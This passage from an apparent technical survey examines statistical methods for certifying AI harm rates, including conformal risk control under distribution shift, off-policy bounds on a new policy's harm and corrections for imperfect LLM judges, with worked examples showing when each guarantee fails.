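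Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, used a known population to test how often conformal risk control exceeds a limit on expected loss. Each loss is the average of four yes/no outcomes that each occur with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the threshold the method chooses, so the expected loss is exactly 1 − λ and can be calculated without a test sample. With ten calibration observations and a limit of 0.4, the method exceeded the limit in 20.92% of 10,000 trials. It still met its guarantee, which applies to the average across trials, because the mean expected loss was 0.336. In a second experiment, on labelling objects in photographs, it exceeded the limit in 43.76% of random splits. Risk-controlling prediction sets with Hoeffding's bound never exceeded the limit, but they returned 3.57 labels per image, compared with 2.93 for conformal risk control.

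A guarantee that holds on average may suit a company that recalibrates often and cares about its total losses. A developer who calibrates once before a release has only one draw of calibration data, so they need a guarantee that holds with high probability, 1 − δ. Even that guarantee doesn't limit how badly the system can perform in the remaining share δ of draws.

Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The error rate among answered inputs can rise as the system abstains more, since refusing one more input may remove a correct answer. The 2022 paper shows that the method can fail by almost any amount when the loss can rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the average guarantee to such cases, including image classifiers that abstain.

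### Deployment on new groups

Both kinds of promise assume that calibration and deployment inputs come from the same population. Zhou and Wang tested what happens when they don't by simulating six groups that differ in how common errors are (5% to 45%), how well the score separates them from other inputs, and whether scores run high or low overall. In the random condition, all six groups appear in both the calibration and the test data. In the grouped condition, three groups provide the calibration data and the other three the test data. Each figure is the share of 100 trials in which the error rate exceeded the budget, with δ = 10%:

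| Rule and budget | Random | New groups | New groups, strictest group's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting, 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting, 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Uncorrected, 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

Across all budgets, these two certified rules had violation rates of 9% to 30% on new groups. The exact 95% interval for the 27% rate is 19% to 37%, so chance doesn't explain the excess over 10%. The evidence is weaker for the 11% and 16% rates, whose intervals include 10%. The random condition used the same bounds and had at most 1% violations, which suggests that the change of groups caused the higher rates.

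A bound can be correct about the calibration population and still give no information about the deployment population. Suppose a developer calibrates where π = 0.1 and deploys where π = 0.3. By the formula for the first population, the error rate at t = 1.32 is 5% in the calibration population and 16.8% in the deployment population.

More calibration data can make this worse. With a budget of 10% and 200 calibration inputs from the first population, the Clopper-Pearson rule let the system answer 54.5% of inputs on average. A threshold with that answer rate has an error rate of about 7% where π = 0.3, which is within the budget only because the rule is conservative with so few calibration inputs. With a very large calibration set, the rule would correctly let the system answer almost everything in the first population, and the system's error rate in the second would approach 30%. A test with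 a small calibration set can therefore make a method look robust to changes that would break it if it had more data.

The violation rate also depends heavily on which groups are missing. Zhou and Wang tested their image detector on images from seven generators, holding three generators out of calibration each time. The Clopper-Pearson rule exceeded a 20% budget in none of the runs whose test data included at most one of the three hardest generators, in 21% of those with two, and in all of those with all three. If every choice of three generators is equally likely, that averages to about 10%. But a developer whose users send images from all three hardest generators will almost certainly exceed the budget.

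In the paper's main comparison for this detector, which used 50 runs, violations rose from 0% on random splits to 6% on new generators, still below the allowed 10%. For machine sounds, with a budget of 40%, violations rose from 0–2% to 18–26% with three of the four scoring methods. With one of these methods, nearly all the violations came from valves. The rule exceeded the budget in 63% of runs that tested on valves without calibrating on them and in none of the others.

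Much smaller changes can be enough to break a guarantee. Brom and Weigang used English requests to set a threshold for a multilingual decision model, with a guarantee of 95% accuracy among the requests it answered. Accuracy on answered English requests was 96.2%, 1.2 percentage points above the guaranteed level. The guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. Accuracy in those 8 was at most 1.1 points lower than in English, while in the other 43 it was at least 1.2 points lower.

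Another test used new requests from the same dataset, in the same language. One model's accuracy was 96.5% on these, compared with 97.5% on the original sample, and Learn then Test's 99% guarantee failed in 30% of draws. Treating a dataset as the population tests the method only on that dataset, and even other items from the same source may differ enough for the guarantee to fail.

### Thresholds for each group

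As a remedy, Zhou and Wang compute a separate threshold for each calibration group, dividing δ among the groups, and deploy the strictest. This reduced the Clopper-Pearson violations on new groups to between 0% and 7%, but the answer rate fell from 62% to 2% with a budget of 10%, and from 90% to 28% with a budget of 20%. Each group has only 200 calibration inputs, and the hardest group determines the threshold. The remedy still has no guarantee for new groups, because a new group may be harder than any in the calibration data.

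A guarantee is possible if the groups are known and only their proportions change. The error rate among all answered inputs is a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so if every group is within the error limit, every mixture of them is too. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models that answer multiple-choice questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They found that a single pooled threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. Thresholds set by topic and difficulty led to no violations in 500 trials for two models on a set of science questions, but lowered the answer rate by 22 to 37 percentage points. Salem and colleagues note that zero in 500 is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%. Although the title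 refers to conformal risk control, the method uses Clopper-Pearson bounds and aims for a high-probability guarantee. It divides δ among the groups but not among the 100 thresholds it tries for each group, so the correction doesn't cover the whole search.

For a group that is missing altogether, the developer needs new labelled data. Brom and Weigang calibrated a weaker, openly available model in English, and its 95% guarantee held in one of the 51 other languages and variants. With 1,000 calibration requests from each language or variant, Learn then Test met the guarantee in 35 of them, but the model then answered a median of only 45 requests in 1,000.

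## Bounds on a new policy computed from an old policy's records

If a system's users stay the same and only its decision rule changes, the developer knows exactly what has changed and can use the old system's records to bound how often the new one would cause harm, without running it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, call this off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Deploying a system to a new group of users requires new labelled data, because nobody knows in advance how that group differs from the old ones.

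Each record contains a situation, the action taken and a loss, here 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. The evaluator multiplies the loss by an importance weight:

w = (probability of the action under the new policy) / (its probability under the old policy).

The expected weighted loss is the new policy's harm rate, because the old probabilities cancel:

sum over actions of old × (new/old) × loss = sum over actions of new × loss.

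*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) lists the method's limitations. The evaluator must know the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have some chance of taking any action the new one might take. The estimate's variance also grows exponentially with the number of actions in a sequence.

### A thousand records without a single harm

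Suppose a complaints system either forwards each complaint to a person or closes it. Closing always harms the customer and forwarding never does, but the evaluator doesn't know this. The old policy closes 0.1% of complaints and the new one would close 10%, so the new policy's harm rate is 10%. In the old records, a closed complaint has weight 10%/0.1% = 100 and a forwarded one has weight 90%/99.9% = 0.90.

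A dataset of 1,000 records has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 36.8% chance of containing no closed complaint. All the weighted losses are then zero, so their average and standard deviation are zero, which makes the Student's t bound zero. The bootstrap bound is also zero, because every resample consists of zeros. Both rules therefore miss on 36.8% of datasets, when only 5% is allowed. They don't miss on the rest, because one closed complaint already gives an estimate of 100/1,000 = 10%.

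Adding records lowers the t bound's miss rate slowly. With 3,000 records, the bound misses 19.9% of the time, because a dataset of that size with one logged harm gives a bound of only 8.8%. With 10,000 records, it still misses 6.7% of the time.

A valid bound has to allow for harms that the records do not contain. No weight exceeds 100, so the new policy's harm rate is at most 100 times the old one's. After 1,000 records with no harm, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the old rate is 0.299%, so the bound on the new rate is 29.9%. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to weighted losses between 0 and 100, gives a bound of 387%, which is uninformative because a rate cannot exceed 100%.

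### Counting harmless outcomes instead

The evaluator can also start from the harmless outcomes, since the harmful and harmless rates add to 100%. They give each harmless record the value 1 and each harmful one the value 0, apply the same weights, and subtract a lower bound on the average from 100%. In a dataset without closed complaints, every weighted value is 0.9009, which leaves 9.91% for harm. The records contain no information about closing complaints, which this calculation treats as harmful and the direct one treats as harmless.

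Calculated this way, the t bound still misses on the same 36.8% of datasets, because 9.91% is below the true value of 10%, but it misses by 0.09 percentage points instead of 10. The miss rate doesn't reflect this difference, so a test should also record how far the bound falls below the true value.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed a lower bound for weighted values like these. It replaces every value above a cut-off c with c, and then computes

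Ȳ − s · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and s are the average and standard deviation of the truncated values. Truncation can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the original one. The last term depends on c instead of on the largest possible weight, and it remains when all the observed values are equal. This is why the bound survives datasets on which the t bound fails. Without truncation, the formula is an older one called the empirical Bernstein bound, and c is the largest possible value.

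For the complaints system with c = 1, the last term is 0.86 percentage points, so the upper bound on harm after 1,000 records with no logged harm is 10.8%. Each logged harm raises the bound, so in this population it is never below the true harm rate.

| Upper bound on harm after 1,000 clean records (true rate 10%) | |
|---|---|
| t or bootstrap, from weighted harms | 0% |
| t or bootstrap, from weighted harmless outcomes | 9.9% |
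| Truncated weights, from harmless outcomes | 10.8% |
| 100 × Clopper-Pearson | 29.9% |
| Empirical Bernstein, from weighted harms | 86% |
| Hoeffding, from weighted harms | 387% |

The truncated bound does well here because closing a complaint is harmful. If closing were harmless, the true harm rate would be zero, but with c = 1 the bound could not fall below 9.9%, however many records the evaluator had. Raising c to 100 removes that limit but increases the last term a hundredfold, and the bound would then need about 58,000 records to fall below 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound multiplied by 100 would need about 6,000 records to do the same.

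Thomas and colleagues bound a reward from below, so an evaluator who wants an upper bound on harm has to truncate the weighted harmless outcomes. Truncating the weighted harms instead would lower the estimated harm, and an upper bound on the reduced average could be far below the true rate. Thomas and colleagues also show that their lower bound holds when the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. Those actions contribute nothing to the weighted average of harmless outcomes, so the evaluator in effect counts them as harmful.

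### Products of many weights

For a sequence of actions, the weight is the product of the ratios for each action. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged actions, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. They recorded 100,000 episodes of 20 decisions each under one policy, and scored them from 0 to 1. The weighted scores of the policy under evaluation averaged 0.191. The largest was about 316, although the theoretical maximum was over a billion. The 95% lower bounds on the average score were:

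| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated weights | 0.154 |
| Anderson's bound, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The best cut-off, c, was around 100. The method chooses c using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest, which keeps the guarantee valid. A Seldonian algorithm separates candidate data from safety data for the same reason.

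A second experiment used a simulator of website visitors, fitted to a large company's data. The old advertising policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, each over a million simulated visitors. The truncated bound needed two million records to show that the new policy was better. Both experiments compare the widths of the bounds without measuring a miss rate.

### Error rates in simulated environments

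Three later papers did measure error rates. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a companion paper, compares the truncated bound with the t bound and a bootstrap that corrects for skewed data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) bootstraps two estimates that use a model of the environment learned from the records. One relies on the model alone, and the other uses it to reduce the noise in a weighted estimate. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) also bootstraps a learned model, and studies when this is valid. The allowed error rate is 5% in all the results below except those for Frozen Lake, which cover several confidence levels.

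| Source | Environment | Trials | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Gamma distribution, 20 to 2,000 values | 100,000 | Truncated: none. t: below 5%, rising towards it. Bootstrap: about 5% |
| Thomas and colleagues | 4 × 4 grid | 100 | None |
| Thomas and colleagues | Mountain Car | 100 | Below 0.6% |
| Thomas and colleagues | Advertising simulator | 10 | None |
| Hanna and colleagues | Mountain Car | 400 | Well below 5%, except with very little data |
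| Hanna and colleagues | CliffWorld, steering around cliffs | 100 | About 5% |
| Kostrikov and Nachum | Frozen Lake, a grid with random slips | 200 | Far too many below 50 episodes, near the allowed rate with more |

Only the gamma experiment has a formula for its true value. Hanna and colleagues estimated theirs from a million episodes under the new policy, which is accurate enough to test the bounds.

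These results are weak evidence about upper bounds on harm, mainly because the first two papers test lower bounds on rewards. When a dataset happens to contain none of the rare large values, its average is too low, which makes a lower bound cautious but can put an upper bound below the true value. In the complaints example, a lower bound of zero on the harm rate would be correct. The t bound's low error rate on the gamma distribution has the same cause. For an upper bound on the same distribution, a standard correction for skewness predicts a miss rate of about 8% with 20 observations.

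The gamma distribution is also an easy test. Thomas and colleagues chose it because its upper tail is "similar to that of importance weighted returns", but the largest of 100,000 gamma draws is typically only about seven times the mean, while the largest of 100,000 weighted scores in their Mountain Car data was over 1,600 times the mean.

The 2015 figures for the grid, Mountain Car and advertising problems are unsafe-return rates, which measure how often the algorithm adopted a policy worse than the existing one, so a low value doesn't show that the bound is good. The algorithm reused test data from earlier rounds, which its proof doesn't allow. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* says the caution of the truncated bound should outweigh the resulting error. It also puts the chance of adopting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrects this to kδ in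 *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

In preliminary experiments on Mountain Car, Hanna and colleagues found that bootstrapped bounds on the weighted returns were overconfident until they rescaled the returns to run from 0 to 1. Mountain Car subtracts one point per step, so all the original returns are negative, and a rare large weight produces a very low value. A dataset without such a value makes the policy look too good, which is the dangerous error. After rescaling, a missing large weight makes the estimate too low, as it does when counting harmless outcomes.

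The learned models in that paper also erred toward underestimating the new policy's value, which is the safe direction for a lower bound. The Mountain Car model assumed that an action missing from the records leaves the car where it is, which is pessimistic because every step loses a point. In CliffWorld, a model that couldn't represent the true dynamics gave a bound that stayed too low as data accumulated. Hanna and colleagues point out that a model that overestimates the value would make the bound unsafe.

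For small datasets, Kostrikov and Nachum add copies of the records with rewards shifted up and down by a quarter of the observed standard deviation. This raised coverage in Frozen Lake to slightly above the intended level. It would not help in the complaints example, because when all losses are zero, the standard deviation is zero and so is the shift. Their proof of validity applies to a simple version of that example, since the old policy takes both actions with positive probability, but it shows validity only as the dataset grows without limit. On three simulated robot-control tasks, they used five random seeds, which is too few to measure a miss rate.

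### Losses without a known limit

The complaints example also shows why every valid bound needs some assumption about the largest possible loss. Suppose a rule sees only the weighted losses, which lie between 0 and b, and returns the bound U when all n of them are zero. Now take a population in which the weighted loss is b with probability just above U/b, and zero otherwise. Its mean is just above U, so the rule misses whenever the dataset contains only zeros, which happens with probability close to (1 − U/b)ⁿ. To keep this at or below δ, the rule needs

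U ≥ b · (1 − δ^(1/n)).

With 1,000 records and δ = 5%, the bound after a clean dataset must be at least 0.3% of b. If b has no limit, no finite bound is high enough.

The same argument works for datasets that are not all zeros. The experimenter can start with any population on which a rule performs well and add a 1-in-100,000 chance of an enormous loss. About 99% of datasets of 1,000 records won't contain that loss, and on these the rule returns the same bounds as before. If the loss is large enough, the true mean exceeds nearly all of those bounds, and the miss rate is close to 99%.

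Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Romano and Wolf (2000) restate it in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* for all distributions with finite moments of every order (the averages of the values, their squares, their cubes and so on). If a method always gives a finite interval for even one of these distributions, its coverage is arbitrarily close to zero for some other one. Chen (2023) applies the result to upper bounds on the mean of non-negative values in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Lower bounds on such a mean are possible because the values can't be below zero. The truncated bound uses this, and it becomes an upper bound on harm only because the harmful and harmless rates add up to 100%.

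Simulation cannot avoid this result. If a rule assumes nothing about large losses, then however many simulated populations it passes on, it will fail on another that differs only in a very rare event. A pass is therefore evidence about populations whose large losses are no rarer and no larger than those in the simulations. The assumption that the real population is of this kind has to come from outside the data. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the usual options: a known maximum, a known limit on the variance, or a condition on how quickly large values become rare.

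A known maximum makes valid bounds possible, but the t bound and the bootstrap remain invalid. Romano and Wolf show that both have worst-case coverage of zero, even for values between 0 and 1. Their example uses an event so rare that most datasets contain only zeros. *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems* (Romano, 2004) adds that for most broad classes of distributions, the t-test's worst-case false-positive rate is 100% at every sample size.

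Romano and Wolf construct an interval for values between 0 and 1 that is always valid and, as the sample grows, becomes as narrow as the interval based on a normal approximation. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that an interval based on a test by Gaffke is similarly efficient. The validity of that interval was a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026.

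### Choosing populations that break a bound

An experimenter can turn this argument into a test. They run the rule on a dataset with no losses, note the bound, and then simulate a population whose true value is just above it and whose losses are as large and as rare as the application allows. For the complaints system, this means keeping the new policy's harm rate at 10% and making the harmful action rarer under the old policy. With 1,000 records, the t bound on weighted harms has these miss rates:

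| Harmful action under the old policy | Weight | Expected harms in the records | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 100 | 6% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% |

An experimenter who stopped at 1% would conclude that the t bound is only slightly too optimistic. The grid should therefore extend to the largest weight that the two policies can produce, which the evaluator can calculate, or at least bound, from the policies. Running more trials is no substitute for extending the grid, because two thousand trials in the second row would measure the 7% accurately but provide no information about the rows below it.

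### Limiting the new policy

A developer can also reduce the largest weight by changing the new policy. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from an existing safe policy and an optimised one, and limit how much more likely any action may become than it was under the safe policy. They use the safe policy's records to choose the limit. In deployment, the system draws actions from one policy and rejects some so that the rest follow the limited policy. The researchers applied this to choosing which data to label and to designing biological molecules. As with conformal risk control, the guarantee covers only the expected loss averaged over calibration datasets.

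For yes/no harms, a limit on the weights also gives a high-confidence bound. If the new policy takes no action more than ten times as often as the old one in the same situation, its harm rate is at most ten times the old rate. If 1,000 records from the old policy contain no harm, the old rate is at most 0.299% with 95% confidence, so the new rate is at most 10 × 0.299% = 2.99%. The developer can choose the multiple after seeing the records, because the bounds for all multiples are correct whenever the bound on the old policy's harm rate is correct.

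## Certifying a language model with an imperfect automated judge

The bounds so far assume that every label is correct. People can't check tens of thousands of outputs, so evaluators often have a second language model, called a judge, label each output as harmful or harmless. A bound computed from these labels applies to the share of outputs the judge labels harmful, which can be higher or lower than the harm rate.

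Suppose a judge flags 60% of harmful outputs (its detection rate) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). If the true harm rate is 5%, the judge flags 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.95% of outputs. With 10,000 outputs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound on the flagged share is typically about 4.3%, which is below the true harm rate. More data makes this worse, because the bound closes in on 3.95%:

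| Judged outputs | Miss rate of a bound that trusts the judge |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | about 45% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The direction of the judge's error depends on the harm rate. Its false alarms and missed harms cancel out at a harm rate of 2.4%, and below that it flags too many outputs. An experimenter who tested only a harm rate of 1% would find that the judge flags about 1.6% of outputs and conclude that trusting it is safe.

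Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using known populations of correct and incorrect answers. Their simulated judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. They ran 10,000 trials at each of 21 true accuracies, with 1,000 judged answers per trial. Confidence intervals that were not corrected for the judge's errors almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

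### Converting the harm limit

If the judge's two error rates are known, the correction is simple:

harm rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the first example, this gives (3.95% − 1%)/59% = 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. In practice the judge's error rates are unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate them from outputs that people have also labelled.

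Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this correction into a test for certifying a language model:

1. People and the judge both label a small calibration set. The evaluator estimates the detection rate d from its n₁ harmful outputs and the false-alarm rate f from its n₀ harmless ones.
2. The evaluator converts the harm limit L into a limit on the flagged share, c = f + (d − f) · L.
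3. The evaluator lowers c by 1.645 standard errors (for δ = 5%), where N is the number of outputs that only the judge labels and SE² = c(1 − c)/N + L² · d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − L)² · f(1 − f)/n₀.
4. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share of the N outputs than this lowered limit.

Suppose the harm limit is 25%, the judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and there are 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs. The harm limit converts to a flag rate of 10% + 80% × 25% = 30%. If 25 of the human-labelled outputs are harmful, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, so the model passes only if the judge flags less than about 25% of outputs, which corresponds to a harm rate of about 19%.

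Nearly all of this margin comes from the human labels. The 10,000 judged outputs contribute about 2% of the variance, so judging a million more would barely reduce the margin.

### How much the judge adds

Feng and colleagues compare their test with three alternatives. One uses only the 100 human labels. Another assumes that the judge's error rates are known exactly. No real evaluator can know them exactly, but this comparison shows how much worse the test performs when it has to estimate them.

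The third is prediction-powered inference. It takes the harm rate among the human-labelled outputs, adds the share of the large set that the judge flags, and subtracts the share of the human-labelled set that it flags. If the labelled sample happens to contain too few harmful outputs, the judge will usually flag too small a share of it as well, so the adjustment raises the estimate to compensate. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight chosen to reduce the estimate's variance.

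These are the approximate results for the 25% example, calculated from each method's variance formula:

| Method | Number of human labels that would be equally precise | Harm rate at which a model passes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 18% |
| Feng and colleagues' test | 130 | 19% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 190 | 20% |
| PPI++ | 230 | 20.5% |
| Judge with known error rates | 5,700 | 24% |

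With this judge, Feng and colleagues' method gains about as much from 10,000 judged outputs as from 30 additional human labels. It uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, while prediction-powered inference also uses how many of the labelled outputs were harmful.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also prove that, for yes/no labels, no standard method is more precise than optimally tuned PPI++. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

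A weak judge can make Feng and colleagues' test worse than human labels alone. For a model near the limit L, their condition for the judge to help is

(d − f)² > (L · d(1 − d) + (1 − L) · f(1 − f)) / (L(1 − L)).

The judge from the first example fails this condition at a limit of 5%, where the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.45. An evaluator with 100 human labels would do better in this test without that judge. The condition becomes harder to meet as the limit falls, because false alarms then outnumber real harms. At a limit of 1%, a judge that catches 90% of harms helps only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.7%.

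Lee and colleagues derived essentially the same condition and checked it for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None of the seven was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Tests on known populations and real datasets

In Feng and colleagues' synthetic experiment, each output is harmful with a chosen probability between 1% and 50%, and the simulated judge mislabels outputs at fixed rates. Each trial has 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, and the harm limit is 25%. Feng and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per setting with δ = 5%.

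They plot the error rates without listing them, and report that every method kept wrong certifications within the allowed rate. Safe models failed certification more often as their harm rate approached the limit, and less often with a better judge. Prediction-powered inference usually failed fewer safe models than their own test, but no practical method did as well as testing with a judge whose error rates are known.

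In another run, they fixed the detection rate at 95% and raised the false-alarm rate in steps from 5% to 75%. Wrong certifications stayed below 5% throughout. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the test was no better at recognising safe models than a test using human labels alone.

Feng and colleagues also restricted the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range, to bring the test's performance closer to what it would be if those rates were known. This reduced missed certifications. However, the tightest ranges in the simulation ran from 1% below to 1% above the judge's true rates, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. Feng and colleagues warn that a wrong range can make the test invalid.

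The tests on real data used three public datasets with human labels, again with 1,000 trials per setting. In each trial, the researchers drew new calibration and judged sets from the dataset and treated the rate over the whole dataset as the true rate.

- **Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive** contain online comments and tweets. The systems under test were two small language models that classified them as toxic or hateful, so the "harm rate" was their rate of misclassification.
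- **SafeRLHF** contains responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, with human safety labels. Here the harm rate was the share of unsafe responses.

Feng and colleagues report that wrong certifications stayed within 5% on all three. They varied the limit from 1% to 99% while each system's true rate stayed fixed. The right decision is easy for most of those limits, and only limits at or just below the true rate seriously challenge the test. One of the classifiers had a true error rate of 41% on the tweets, so the challenging limits for that system were again far above the low ones a safety evaluator would want.

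Chen and colleagues' simulations have the same gap, because the lowest true rate they used was 10%. They ran 1,000 trials per setting, with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. Coverage was close to the nominal 90% for most of the corrected methods and often above it for Rogan-Gladen. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, where they could compare each interval with the full set of human votes. There, intervals computed by treating the judge's verdicts as correct had 0% coverage in several cases. Rogan-Gladen intervals had 100% coverage but were 76 to 96 percentage points wide.

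### A guarantee with a remainder

Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples. Their theorem bounds the probability of a wrong certification by δ plus a remainder of the order of

1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀.

With 25 harmful outputs in the calibration set, 1/√n₁ is 20 percentage points, while δ is only 5%. The theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies these terms, so it can't rule out a high error rate at this sample size. Reducing 1/√n₁ to one percentage point would take 10,000 harmful calibration examples. The evidence that the test is safe with 100 labels therefore comes from the simulations and applies only to populations like the simulated ones.

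The theorem also describes the test's error rate as conditional on the calibration set, which can't be right. One of the paper's examples has 25 labelled tweets, a limit of 30% and a classifier whose true error rate is 41%. The judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 tweets that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the estimated false-alarm rate was 53% and the converted limit was 67%. If the judged set is large, the classifier passes under the formula whenever the judge flags less than about 53% of the tweets. (The standard error printed in the paper gives a threshold of 46%, but it fits the formula only if the judged set also had 25 tweets.) The judge actually flagged 45%, so with this calibration set, a large judged set would lead to a wrong certificate almost every time.

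The proof treats the estimated error rates as random, so the allowed miss rate of 5% is an average over calibration sets. This matters to a developer who labels one calibration set and reuses it for many models. If that set makes the judge look too prone to false alarms, every model slightly above the limit may pass. The 5% still applies to each certificate before the calibration set is drawn, but the errors are correlated because the certificates share that set.

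### Rare harms

With a harm limit of 1%, the main problem is the calibration set. If the true rate is 1%, a random sample of 100 outputs has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no harmful example, which leaves the evaluator no data to estimate the detection rate. The synthetic experiment included models with a 1% harm rate, but its limit was 25%, so those models were well below the limit and certifying them was correct.

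Whether the test is useful at a 1% limit depends on the judge. With the 90% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the limit converts to a flagged share of 10.8%, which uncertainty about the false-alarm rate lowers to about 5.8%. A model that never produces a harmful output still has a flagged share of 10%, so it usually fails, and the test is too cautious to be useful.

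A judge with few false alarms creates the opposite problem. Suppose the detection rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and the model's harm rate is exactly 1%, so it should fail. In 27.5% of calibration sets of 100 outputs, at least one output is harmful and the judge labels all 100 correctly. The estimated detection rate is then 100% and the estimated false-alarm rate is zero, so both of the judge's variance terms are zero. With 10,000 judged outputs, the model then passes if its flagged share is below 0.84%. Its expected flagged share is 0.70%, so it passes about 95% of the time in these cases. Even if the evaluator refuses to certify when the calibration set contains no harmful output, it wrongly certifies the model about 26% of the time overall.

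Prediction-powered inference does worse in this population. The judge makes no mistakes on 61% of calibration sets, and the method then treats it as perfect. The resulting upper bound falls below the true value about 58% of the time.

Coverage was also low in other simulations with few labels. In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95% intervals had about 58% coverage when 10% of 500 observations had labels and those labels were used both to fit the prediction rule and to make the correction. Using different parts of the data for the two steps largely solved this. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports coverage of 81% to 87% with 20 labels for one method of recalibrating the predictions. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), whose method chooses which items to label as it goes, lists severe undercoverage for rare events as an open problem.

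Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds. Lee and colleagues avoid zero variance by adding one correct and one incorrect judgment to each calibration group. In the example with a 1% limit, making the same adjustment to a perfect calibration set would push Feng and colleagues' passing threshold below zero, so no model could pass.

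An evaluator can do better by collecting harmful examples deliberately. The flagged share is at least the harm rate times the detection rate, so

harm rate ≤ flagged share / detection rate.

Suppose the judge catches 60 of 100 known harmful outputs. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the detection rate, with an allowed miss rate of 2.5%, is 49.7%. If the judge flags 10 of the model's 10,000 outputs, the upper bound on the flagged share, also at 2.5%, is 0.18%. Dividing the second bound by the first gives an upper bound of 0.37% on the harm rate, with an overall miss rate of at most 5%. If the judge flags 70 outputs, the bound on the harm rate is 1.8% and the model fails. This method needs no estimate of the false-alarm rate, but false alarms make the bound higher. It assumes that the judge would catch the model's own harmful outputs as often as it caught the known ones.

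### Calibration data from somewhere else

Deliberately collecting examples changes the harm rate in the calibration set. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows this change because it depends only on the judge's two error rates, but prediction-powered inference does not allow it.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. An evaluator calibrates it on an older model with a harm rate of 5%, then uses it to evaluate a new model with a harm rate of 25%. The judge flags 14% of the old model's outputs and 30% of the new one's. Prediction-powered inference estimates the new model's harm rate as 5% + (30% − 14%) = 21%, however many labels the evaluator collects. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 25%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations with a fixed test accuracy of 50% and calibration accuracies from 25% to 75%. This difference is the best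 reason to prefer Feng and colleagues' approach despite its lower precision.

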